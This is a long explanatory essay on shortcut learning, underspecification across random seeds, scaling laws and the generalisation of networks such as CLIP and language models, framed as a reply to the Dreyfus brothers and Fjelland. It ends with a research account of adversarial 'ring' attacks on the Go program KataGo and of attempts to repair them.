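Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere, as snow does in the wolf pictures. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued that many seemingly unrelated failures of deep learning were cases of shortcut learning.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When they put the shapes in other positions, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing, because it had learned the positions. Counting white pixels would also have worked in training, since the moons were smaller than the stars.

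The same thing has happened in hospitals. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan. Because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others, the hospital was a fairly good clue to the diagnosis. Background still misleads much newer systems. According to *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), large models that handle both pictures and text report objects that are not there, partly because those objects often appeared in similar scenes during training.

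Networks that use shortcuts do generalise, sometimes very widely. Geirhos and colleagues point out that image networks label a huge range of abstract patterns "guitar" with high confidence, although many of the patterns look like noise to a person. They describe this as a failure to generalise "in the intended direction", which is close to the Dreyfus brothers' earlier point that a network may have a different definition of the type.

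But animals use shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, which rats see poorly, but were actually smelling the paint. The rats had bodies and needs, and they still settled on a different rule from the one the experimenters had in mind. Students who pass an exam by rote also learn something that works on the test and fails outside it, so the brothers could not answer that shortcuts come only from lacking *human* needs. A body and a culture therefore do not always prevent shortcuts, though people rely on background less than networks do when they recognise objects.

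### Fifty networks that differed only in their starting values

The claim that networks will disagree with each other is easier to test, because a researcher can train the same network many times. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 image networks of a standard design called ResNet-50, using the same pictures and procedure each time. They varied only the random seed, the number that determines such things as a network's starting weights.

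D'Amour and colleagues tested the networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, using pictures they had kept out of training. They then tested them on ObjectNet, which shows some of the same kinds of object in unusual positions and settings. They also tested 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, all started from the same network, which had already been trained on a much bigger collection. Two networks disagree on a picture when they give it different labels.

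| | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| Average disagreement between pairs on ImageNet | 16.0% | 6.4% |
| Accuracy on ObjectNet | 25.9% | 52.0% |
| Average disagreement between pairs on ObjectNet | 50.9% | 25.3% |

The 50 ResNet networks scored almost identically on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. When D'Amour and colleagues heavily pixelated the same pictures, the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's score on ordinary pictures also did little to predict its score on distorted ones. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many networks that do equally well on the standard test but behave differently elsewhere.

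These results support the brothers' prediction only in a weaker form, because the networks did not differ completely. On ObjectNet, two ResNet networks gave the same answer to about 49% of the pictures, though each was right about only 26%. They must therefore have given the same wrong answer to at least 23% of the pictures. With so many possible labels, this can hardly be chance. To a large extent, the networks shared a definition of the type that differed from ours.

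D'Amour and colleagues found a similar spread in medicine. They trained ten copies of a network to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting values for the last stage of training. The copies performed similarly on photographs from the kinds of camera used in training, but differed more on those from a new kind. A clinic with the new camera could therefore get a better or worse network by chance, and could not tell which from the standard test.

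Careful training on the same data cannot remove every shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they suspected of being cancerous. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, so a network that ignored it would probably have scored worse on the standard test. In the wolf example, by contrast, a network could use the animal rule without lowering its score.

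The brothers had also complained in 1992 that researchers trained many networks and publicised the one that did best on some extra test cases. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines whether such winners stay ahead. It measures certified robustness, the share of cases in which a proof guarantees that small changes to the input will not change the answer. For networks that read handwritten digits, the correlation between scores on two different test sets was at least 96.6%. For networks trained on the Mars Frost image set, it fell as low as 31.1%, so the network that did best on one test might not stand out on another.

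### Language models and rare words

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) asked the same question about language models in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. They compared models that differed only in their random seed, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights, all tiny by current standards. At 4,662 points in a collection of texts, they measured how much two models' probabilities for the next word differed.

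Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(s) log(p(s)/q(s)), where p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that the two models give to s as the next word. It is zero if the models agree exactly. If p is 0.5 for both "cat" and "dog", and q is 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", the divergence is about 0.51.

The models became more alike at first, when they had learned little more than how common each word is. They then grew apart as they began to use the context, even though they were all getting better at predicting the text. Later they slowly became more alike again, with the larger models doing so faster. The smallest models ended about as far apart as they had started.

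After training, the models made similar predictions for common words and grammatical words such as "the". Their predictions for rare words differed more than they had before training. (Untrained models agree fairly well because they give every word roughly the same probability.) Larger models disagreed less in this experiment, but the disagreement lasted longest where there were the fewest examples, and an unfamiliar situation is an extreme case of having few examples.

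### What training adds to the examples

One reply to the Dreyfus brothers is that the usual training method, which adjusts the weights in small steps, tends to find simple rules among the many that fit the examples. This is why a network seldom learns a rule as contrived as "snow, except in photograph 37", and why it can generalise at all.

But a rule that is simple for a network need not be simple for a person. Snow is a large bright area, while a wolf's face is a complicated shape that varies with the angle and the light. Geirhos and colleagues note that the usual measure of error encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple way to tell the classes apart. A preference for simplicity can therefore lead a network to identify wolves by the snow around them.

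The design of a network affects which rules are simple. The network that learned the positions of the stars and moons connected every unit in one layer to every unit in the next. A convolutional network could not have used that shortcut, because it applies the same small detector all over the picture. Its designer builds in only the assumption that a thing stays the same when it moves. The Dreyfus brothers would object that this again builds in the answer, but the assumption holds for stars, wolves and tumours alike. The design therefore escapes their dilemma that a network has either no guidance or guidance that suits only one context.

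Researchers can also compare a network's answers with people's judgments of similarity. Geirhos and colleagues discuss pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People go by the shape and see a cat, while standard image networks in 2020 mostly went by the texture and answered "elephant". Researchers had already reduced this preference for texture by changing the training pictures, which is evidence against the claim that a network needs a human body to sort objects as we do. It is weaker evidence about everyday situations, because people had to notice the difference before they could correct it, and nobody has a list of all the ways a network's classifications might differ from ours.

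### Do separately trained networks come to agree?

A more ambitious reply is that networks become more alike as they improve, because they are all learning about the same world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different designs, goals and data, including some trained on pictures and others on text, are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality".

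A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called the input's representation, and treats inputs with similar lists as similar. To compare two networks, a researcher can take one input, find the ten inputs nearest to it in each network, and count how many appear in both sets. If four do, the overlap is 0.4. Huh and colleagues used this kind of comparison.

Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that part of the trend came from how similarity was measured. Scores can be higher by chance when networks are larger or when researchers compare many layers and keep the best match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by checking what scores they got from shuffled data. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the rise with size then largely disappeared for measures that compare representations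 as a whole, but remained for measures of shared neighbours. As networks grew, they agreed more on which inputs were close to each other, but not on how close. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the correction itself could have removed the trend in the overall measures, so it is still unsettled whether that trend is real.

The agreement on neighbours matters most for the Dreyfus brothers' objection, because they asked which cases a network treats as similar. They expected networks to group cases in unrelated ways, but larger networks increasingly group them in related ways.

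Agreement among networks does not make them right, however. If most photographs of wolves on the internet have snow in them, networks could all learn to identify wolves by the snow. Philosophers call a version of this the disjunction problem. If a state inside a network occurs both for wolves and for huskies on snow, it is unclear whether the state represents wolves or "wolf or husky on snow". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the problem against Huh and colleagues and warns that, under their hypothesis, a spurious correlation could be mistaken for genuine representation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations become alike but rejects the inference from this to a shared underlying reality.

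Networks can also behave alike for different internal reasons. In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), copies of a language model with 14 million weights, trained from different random seeds, learned to tell apart the senses of ambiguous words at about the same pace. But the parts of the network that contributed most to this ability were in different layers from copy to copy.

### Concepts first, cases later

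In 1992 the Dreyfus brothers proposed a remedy based on their account of skill, in which learners start with general rules and concepts from their teachers and only later rely on cases. Future experts with similar teaching therefore begin their practice with similar habits. Experience then changes each of them differently, but rarely so much that they respond to a situation in completely different ways. A network that learned concepts first and cases later might generalise as predictably as experts do, at least in an isolated field such as chess.

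The Dreyfus brothers thought that most useful concepts, such as a weakened king's side in chess, have no exact definition, and that people learn them only from many examples. A designer would therefore have to reproduce the way concepts emerge from experience before starting the main training, and the brothers thought nobody had any idea how to do this.

Developers of large language models start with an enormous number of cases, but the cases are texts, and many texts teach concepts. A chess manual, for instance, explains what a weak king's side is and then shows examples. Developers usually then train the same network on particular tasks, so all the versions they make from it share a common background. No designer had to work out how concepts emerge, which the Dreyfus brothers had thought necessary.

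The BiT networks are a partial test of whether a shared start produces agreement. All 30 started from the same trained network, and on ObjectNet they disagreed half as often as the ResNet networks, which started from scratch. This fits the brothers' account, but BiT was also a bigger network trained on far more pictures, and either difference might explain the result. Its first stage of training was also on pictures, so the networks shared earlier cases rather than a theory.

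*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) comes closer to teaching concepts. It compared image networks guided by language during training with ordinary ones on tests for shortcuts. One test, Waterbirds, shows birds against backgrounds that conflict with their usual ones. The guided networks did better, and maps of what influenced their answers showed more weight on the bird and less on the background. But these networks learned from words and pictures together, so the experiment does not show that the concepts have to come first.

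People can also tell a language model what type they have in mind, for example by asking it to go by the animal and ignore the background. The 100 wolf and husky photographs lacked that information, but a description can be incomplete too. For *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), researchers gave language models programming tasks with ambiguous descriptions and asked for several solutions to each. On one set of short tasks, between 50.3% and 73.0% of the ambiguous descriptions, depending on the model, led to ten programs that all behaved the same way. The models had settled on one reading, often not the intended one, and the user could not tell from the programs that there was another. The problem was much smaller when the description also included example inputs with their correct outputs.

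## Whether more data and larger models remove the problem

The simplest reply to the Dreyfus brothers is to train on many more examples, of many more kinds, with a network large enough to learn from them. The internet contains plenty of photographs of wolves on grass, for example, and each one counts against the snow rule. AI researchers call this approach scaling, which means improving a network by adding data, weights and computation, without a new principle.

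### The case for scaling

Broader training data makes many unfamiliar situations familiar, just as adding mail from France would make the barred 7 familiar. A language model learns from a large share of what people have put online, including court judgments, repair manuals and quarrels between neighbours. Few of the situations users describe to it will be wholly unlike anything in that data.

Supporters also argue that a network has to find structure in such varied material to predict it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), holds that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. He calls the predictor a compressor because the two are equivalent. A file takes up less space if it uses short codes for the words that a good predictor expects.

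Arithmetic shows why compression might favour structure. There are 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another. A network could store every answer, but learning how to carry would take far fewer weights, and a network that had learned to carry would also correctly answer sums missing from its training texts. Weights & Biases, which makes tools for training networks, reports that the OpenAI team behind GPT-4.5 thought of training as compression and believed that a model that predicts unseen data well has discovered structure in the world.

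The philosophers Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, defend a more careful version. Their null hypothesis, which they would give up only if the evidence went against it, is that a language model merely retrieves stored text. This is a good starting point because networks can memorise the answers to millions of examples even when the labels are random. But they conclude that language models can also blend patterns from their training data into new outputs.

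Finally, supporters point to abilities that nobody programmed. Developers train language models mainly to predict the next word, but the models can also translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems, and larger models do these things better. If a network needs general rules to predict so much material, the Dreyfus brothers' worry about similarity also becomes less serious, because far fewer contrived rules fit everything on the internet than fit 100 photographs of wolves and huskies.

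### What a scaling law measures

Researchers have found that a network's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls along a regular curve as they add data, weights or computation. The programming podcast CoRecursive reproduces the best-known charts, from a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. The curve is a power law:

L(N) ≈ c · N^(−b)

Here L is the loss on text the network did not train on, N is the amount of training text, and c and b are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. The same form holds when N stands for the number of weights or the amount of computation. If b is 0.1, ten times as much text multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79, and halving the loss takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much text.

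Such a law lets a developer estimate how much a larger network will reduce the loss before paying to train it. But the test text comes from the same sources as the training text, so the law describes loss on the training distribution. The snow rule also worked perfectly on its training distribution but failed elsewhere.

### How quickly unfamiliar kinds run out

In *Deep Learning*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), a long-standing critic of deep learning, conceded that with infinite data and computation there might be little need for any other technique. But he objected that data are never infinite, so a network often has to extrapolate beyond its examples instead of filling in the gaps between them.

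To see how serious this could be, suppose that situations come in distinct kinds, ranked from most common to rarest, and that the kind with rank k occurs with probability proportional to k^(−a), where a is greater than 1. When a is close to 1, the distribution has a long tail, with much of the probability spread over rare kinds.

After N cases, a system has probably met a kind if N times the kind's probability is at least about 1. This holds for kinds up to a rank of about N^(1/a). The chance that the next case is of an unseen kind is roughly the total probability of all the kinds beyond that rank. For a power law, the total beyond rank K is proportional to K^(−(a − 1)). Putting N^(1/a) in place of K gives:

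chance of an unseen kind ∝ N^(−(1 − 1/a))

If a is 2, the exponent is −1/2, so cutting the chance to a tenth takes 100 times as much data. If a is 1.25, the exponent is −1/5, and the same cut takes 100,000 times as much. Including the constants, the chances are as follows.

| Cases seen | Chance that the next is of an unseen kind, a = 2 | The same, a = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.7% | 17% |
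| 1 million | 0.07% | 7% |
| 100 million | 0.007% | 3% |

Nobody knows the exponent for everyday life, and it would depend on how finely we divided situations into kinds. Long tails do occur, however. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts, mostly kinds of object, appeared in large collections of captioned pictures. In every collection, a large fraction of the concepts were rare. The same concepts tended to be rare across collections, so adding another crawl of the web may not fill the gaps.

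The model favors scaling in one respect, because it assumes that the probabilities never change. Landgrebe and Smith argue that they do change in human life.

### Unseen kinds with familiar parts

In another respect the model greatly overestimates failure. The chance of failing on an unseen kind is the chance of meeting one multiplied by the error rate when that happens, and the model sets that error rate to 1. A network that has learned to carry digits has an error rate near zero on sums it has never seen.

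Many new kinds are combinations of old ones. For example, 100 animals and 100 styles of picture give 10,000 combinations, but a system that has learned each animal and each style separately might handle them all. Definitions also combine familiar concepts. Marcus made up the word "schmister" for a sister over 10 and under 21. Anyone who knows about sisters and ages can use the word at once, and he presented this as something deep learning could not do. Current chatbots can, so networks can learn at least some of the structure he had in mind.

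The case for scaling therefore depends on the error rate on unseen kinds. Researchers have tried to measure it, most thoroughly for image networks.

### Why CLIP did better on unusual pictures

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures and the text that accompanied them on the web. CLIP turns each picture and each caption into a list of numbers. It is trained to make a picture's list closer to the list for its own caption than to the lists for other captions. To label a new picture, a user supplies captions such as "a photo of a wolf" and "a photo of a husky", and CLIP picks the closest.

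CLIP coped much better than earlier networks with drawings, odd angles and other departures from ordinary photographs. To say how much better, researchers have to allow for the fact that a network with a higher score on ordinary pictures usually scores higher on unusual ones as well. They do so with a measure called effective robustness, which Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, define as follows:

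ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of network f on the standard ImageNet test, and acc₂ is its accuracy on a test with a different distribution, such as sketches. The function β is a curve fitted to networks trained only on ImageNet, and it predicts such a network's acc₂ from its acc₁. If ρ is zero, the network does no better on the second test than its score on the first predicts.

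CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways, and Fang and colleagues tested which of them mattered for robustness. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training pictures. They trained one network on the pictures with this text and another on the same pictures with ordinary category labels. Both stayed close to the curve for ImageNet networks, so the text by itself added little or no effective robustness.

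Size did not explain the gain either. Earlier researchers had trained networks on random portions of the same collection, and the smaller portions gave lower accuracy but the same effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's advantage came almost entirely from the variety of its pictures. Language helped indirectly, because pictures that already have captions don't need to be sorted into fixed categories, which makes a varied collection much easier to assemble. In the 2026 experiments, language guidance reduced reliance on backgrounds, which suggests that language can sometimes help directly too.

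The finding about size is the important one for the dispute with Dreyfus. More data of the same sort improved networks on both ordinary and unusual pictures, but only broader data changed the relation between the two scores.

### Removing the pictures closest to the test

Perhaps CLIP's training data were so broad that they contained the test pictures. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) checked this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, using LAION-400M, a public collection of the kind used for CLIP. LAION-400M contained near duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in a standard test of sketches, while ImageNet's training pictures contained near duplicates of 0.04%. A version of CLIP trained on LAION got 69% of the duplicated sketches right, but only 35% of those with no close counterpart.

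Resemblance mattered, and the researchers tested how much. They added ImageNet's pictures to about 200 million from LAION. For each test sketch, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet and deleted every LAION picture that resembled the sketch more closely. This removed 8.3 million pictures and left a collection no more similar to the test sketches than ImageNet is. They then retrained CLIP from scratch on this collection.

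The new CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would have scored about 14%, so the new CLIP still had an effective robustness of about 31 percentage points. Close copies therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

The experiment measures generalisation to new combinations. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed similar sketches of dogs from the training data but kept sketches of cats and photographs of dogs. They did not try to remove every sketch, because they saw no clear way to decide what counts as one, for example whether a tattoo does. They also measured similarity with another CLIP network instead of human judgment, though they report that the two agree well. Within these limits, the result is good evidence that the error rate on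 unseen kinds can be far below 1.

### The price of rare concepts

Udandarao and colleagues had less encouraging results. They compared the number of times each concept appeared in the training data of 34 models with the models' performance on it. Ten of the models were versions of CLIP and the others generated pictures from text. Performance rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

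accuracy ≈ s + t · log₁₀(n)

Here n is the number of training pictures that show the concept and mention it in the caption, and s and t are constants. Each equal gain in accuracy therefore requires ten times as many examples as the one before. The pattern remained when the researchers removed the 50 million training pictures most similar to the tests, and again when they used entirely artificial data. Models also did much worse on a new test of rare concepts.

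Suppose that t in the formula is 10 percentage points, and that one concept has 100,000 pictures and another has 100. The network then scores 30 points higher on the common concept. If a developer collects ten times as many pictures of everything, both scores rise by 10 points and the gap is still 30, at least until the score on the common concept can't rise any further. On this pattern, scaling improves performance on unfamiliar things but doesn't make a network less dependent on familiarity. To close the gap, a developer has to look for rare things on purpose.

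However, the tests partly measure vocabulary. To label a picture of a tench, a network must have learned what the word "tench" refers to, which it can't learn from general structure alone. A person who has never heard of a tench can't name one either, though she can see that it is a fish. CLIP could evidently recognize familiar concepts in unfamiliar styles, but it needed examples of a rare concept to name it. Fjelland's everyday situations could resemble either case.

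These experiments show that the breadth of the training data matters more than its volume. But they all used networks that are small by 2026 standards and that only matched or generated pictures, so the results do not show how well a current language model handles a new kind of situation.

### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

Until recently, the leading companies rarely published their loss curves. In November 2026 OpenAI published loss curves for its base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training. It tested the models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training.

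The measure is log-perplexity, another name for the loss. To calculate it, one takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, then averages the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). If a model gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.4 after "I really like", the loss for that word is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92.

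*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, which correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40% for the correct next piece of text. OpenAI also reported that a model with a loss of about 0.76, or a probability of 47%, had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

Cotra and Denain (2026), of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied data from 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This acceleration is hard to reconcile with the idea that prediction had reached its limit.

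It is less clear how much of the fall came from size. Under a power law alone, each further increase in data gives a smaller reduction, so a sudden steepening suggests that something else changed as well. An anonymous commentator, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at the same time as several increases in size. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* thinks that much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using computation more efficiently. If so, the fall is only partly due to scaling in the strict sense. This makes little difference to Fjelland's conclusion, because he also denied that better technology would help.

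Mowshowitz lists other weaknesses in the data. The test set is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into pieces, which alone can change the average loss per piece. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out.

### Falling loss and unfamiliar cases

The test code was new to the models, so the improvement cannot come from stored copies of it. But code is among the most common material in their training data, so a low loss on the test code is evidence that they generalise to new instances of a familiar kind.

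Loss is also an average, and rare cases hardly affect it. Suppose one piece of text in a thousand belongs to a kind the model has barely seen, and the loss is 5 on those pieces and 0.76 on the rest. The average is then about 0.764. If the model learned to predict the rare pieces as well as the others, the average would fall by 0.004, or little more than two months' progress at the pace before 2026. The published curve would therefore look nearly the same whether a model became much better at unfamiliar cases or did not improve on them at all. Fehlauer and colleagues found that language models differ most over rare words, which is a reason to measure such cases separately.

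The loss of a base model also does not determine what the finished product can do. Mowshowitz points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although progress was rapid in those years. Most of that progress came from later training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is adjusted to reinforce whatever led to success. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and a later OpenAI model, o3, had roughly the same loss, but they scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability.

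Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, published his own company's curve in reply to OpenAI's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool and a useful forecast of a model's strength at the end of the first stage of training, but warns that it does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much loss misses by comparing open-weight reasoning models with the same loss. Their score on a capability index still rose 52% as fast as that of the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

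Reinforcement learning raises the question of familiarity again, because developers choose the tasks that a model practises. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress sped up on other measures around the time reasoning models appeared, but not on WeirdML V2, a test in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no access to other tools. One explanation it offers is that developers had not focused their training on this setup. Models kept improving on the test at the same rate as before, so practice may have sped up progress only on tasks similar to those practised. That fits the image experiments, although a single test is weak evidence.

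The mathematical results are the best evidence for the reply, since a new theorem is by definition absent from the training data. But as Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked when the figures came out, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Developers can use loss to predict that a model will be stronger, but they have to test it on unfamiliar tasks to find out which ones it can do.

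### What no amount of scaling could show

Scaling is a relevant reply to Fjelland only where he predicts that machines will fail at some task. It does not address the claim that computers cannot be intelligent because they are not in the world, since neither a larger network nor more text will give a computer a body or a childhood.

Better performance cannot answer some objections to machine intelligence. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, whose programmers had stored a sensible reply to anything a judge might say. It would talk exactly as an adult does, but according to Millière and Buckner, philosophers generally agree that it would not be intelligent. That verdict rests on how Blockhead works, so the objection fails for any network that works differently, and researchers can investigate whether a given network does.

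Researchers can't investigate Fjelland's reason in a similar way, because a computer lacks a human upbringing whatever its scores. But if a computer's successes can't be evidence against his argument, then failures such as Mitsuku's confusion about shaking hands can't be evidence for it.

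## Go and mathematics, where the rules are fixed

Fjelland allows that a network could master a skill in an idealised world, and Dreyfus and Dreyfus had allowed nearly as much in 1992. They saw "no obvious theoretical reason" why a neural network should fail at something like chess, because human needs, desires and the social habits people learn by imitation hardly matter there. They thought networks might become experts in other isolated domains too. But they called the practical problems immense and saw no ground for optimism about general intelligence in the next century.

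The Dreyfus brothers were right that a machine could succeed at Go, but mostly wrong about what that would take. They expected that a designer would have to reproduce the way concepts emerge before training a network on cases. AlphaGo's engineers started with cases, and later Go programs did not need games between people. Because Fjelland and the Dreyfus brothers all allowed for success at Go, it is not evidence against them. It leaves open how complete the programs' skill is and how much of human thought belongs to the idealised world.

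### How AlphaGo combined judgement with search

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. There are about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so no program can examine them all.

AlphaGo used neural networks to choose which positions to examine. A policy network gave higher probabilities to moves that strong players would be likely to choose, which kept the search to plausible moves. A value network estimated who would win from a given position, so the program could judge a line of play without following it to the end. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes KataGo, a later program of the same kind in which a single network gives both outputs. KataGo was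 the strongest publicly available Go program when the paper was written.

KataGo's search builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. To decide where to look next, it starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the most promising move. In its simplest form, the rule is to follow the move a with the highest value of:

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average estimated chance of winning after move a, and P(a) is the policy's probability for move a. N is the number of times the search has passed through the position, n(a) is the number of those times it took move a, and c is a constant.

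Suppose that c is 1 and N is 100. The policy gives one move a probability of 0.6, and the search has tried it 80 times with an average of 0.55. Its total is 0.55 + 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.62. Another move has a probability of 0.1 and an average of 0.50, but the search has tried it four times, so its total is 0.50 + 0.1 × 10/5, or 0.70. The search tries the second move next, although the policy gives the first a higher probability. When the search ends, the program normally plays the move it has tried most often. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, the number of such passes the program makes before each move.

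The program generates its training data through self-play, by playing games against itself. After each game, training adjusts the policy towards the moves that the search favoured and the value towards the actual result. The search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone, so training on them improves the network, and the next search starts from that improved network.

A network playing without search resembles Julio Kaplan in the Dreyfus brothers' experiment, since neither can calculate what might happen next. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's network without search plays about as well as one of the top 100 players in Europe. Much of the program's skill is therefore in its immediate response to the whole position, which is where the brothers located human expertise. Russell and Norvig asked how a grandmaster comes to think of the right move. A trained policy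 network shows one way this could happen, though people may do it differently.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained another program, the attacker, only to beat KataGo. It played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it began to win. The researchers trained it only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. During its search, the attacker could run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights.

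Wang and colleagues' first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. These wins were close to a technicality, and when the researchers barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

They trained a new attacker against the repaired program, and it found a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning is above 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the ring is lost. More search helped KataGo, but not enough:

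| KataGo's search per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|
| None | 100% of 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% of 50 |

According to Wang and colleagues, KataGo at 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, it needs more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

The attacker plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, an expert player, studied its games and repeated the strategy without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server, and even won after giving the program a head start of nine stones, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the strategy against KataGo and four other strong Go programs.

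KataGo's mistake is a shortcut like the wolf classifier's. Its network has learned some way of judging whether a group of stones is safe that works in almost every game but fails for rings. People do not find the position difficult, and a strong player can easily explain to a novice how to defend against the attack.

### Attempts at repair

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. The original attacker soon lost all 50 games against one of the new networks searching only 32 visits a move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the new networks, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of 400 games against KataGo searching 4,096 visits a move.

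Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether more thorough repairs would hold. They began with KataGo's own networks, which had by then been trained much more on rings. One new attacker won 91% of its games at 512 visits without using a ring, because KataGo kept giving away two stones for nothing in a situation where a rule against repeating positions stopped it from recapturing. KataGo's developer added such positions and more rings to the training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring attacker, which won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

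They also ran an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the earlier attackers, but the ninth attacker, which had used about a quarter as much computation as KataGo's defence, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A separate attacker, trained from an early starting point, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the arms race made KataGo harder to beat.

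KataGo's developer had suggested that the small detectors in its convolutional network led it to judge groups by local features that are misleading for large rings. In the last repair, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer instead, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. A ring attacker still beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The convolutional design is therefore an unlikely cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself.

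KataGo has become stronger since then, and in April 2026 its website announced a new, larger network for self-play. But strength alone is a poor reason to expect that the weakness has gone, because KataGo was also getting stronger when each repair failed.

### Positions that self-play never reaches

The positions that arise in a game depend on who is playing. Let P(f, g) be the distribution of positions when program f plays program g. Self-play trains f on positions from P(f, f), and its average error on them becomes very small. An attacker is a program g chosen to make f's error on P(f, g) as large as possible. That error can be large even when the error on P(f, f) is small, because a kind of position that almost never arises when f plays itself may arise in every game against g.

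Rings are rare when KataGo plays itself. When one does appear, the opponent misjudges it in the same way and may not attack it, so the game does little to correct the network's evaluation. In theory, idealised self-play would produce a strategy that no opponent could exploit, but real training covers only a tiny fraction of possible positions.

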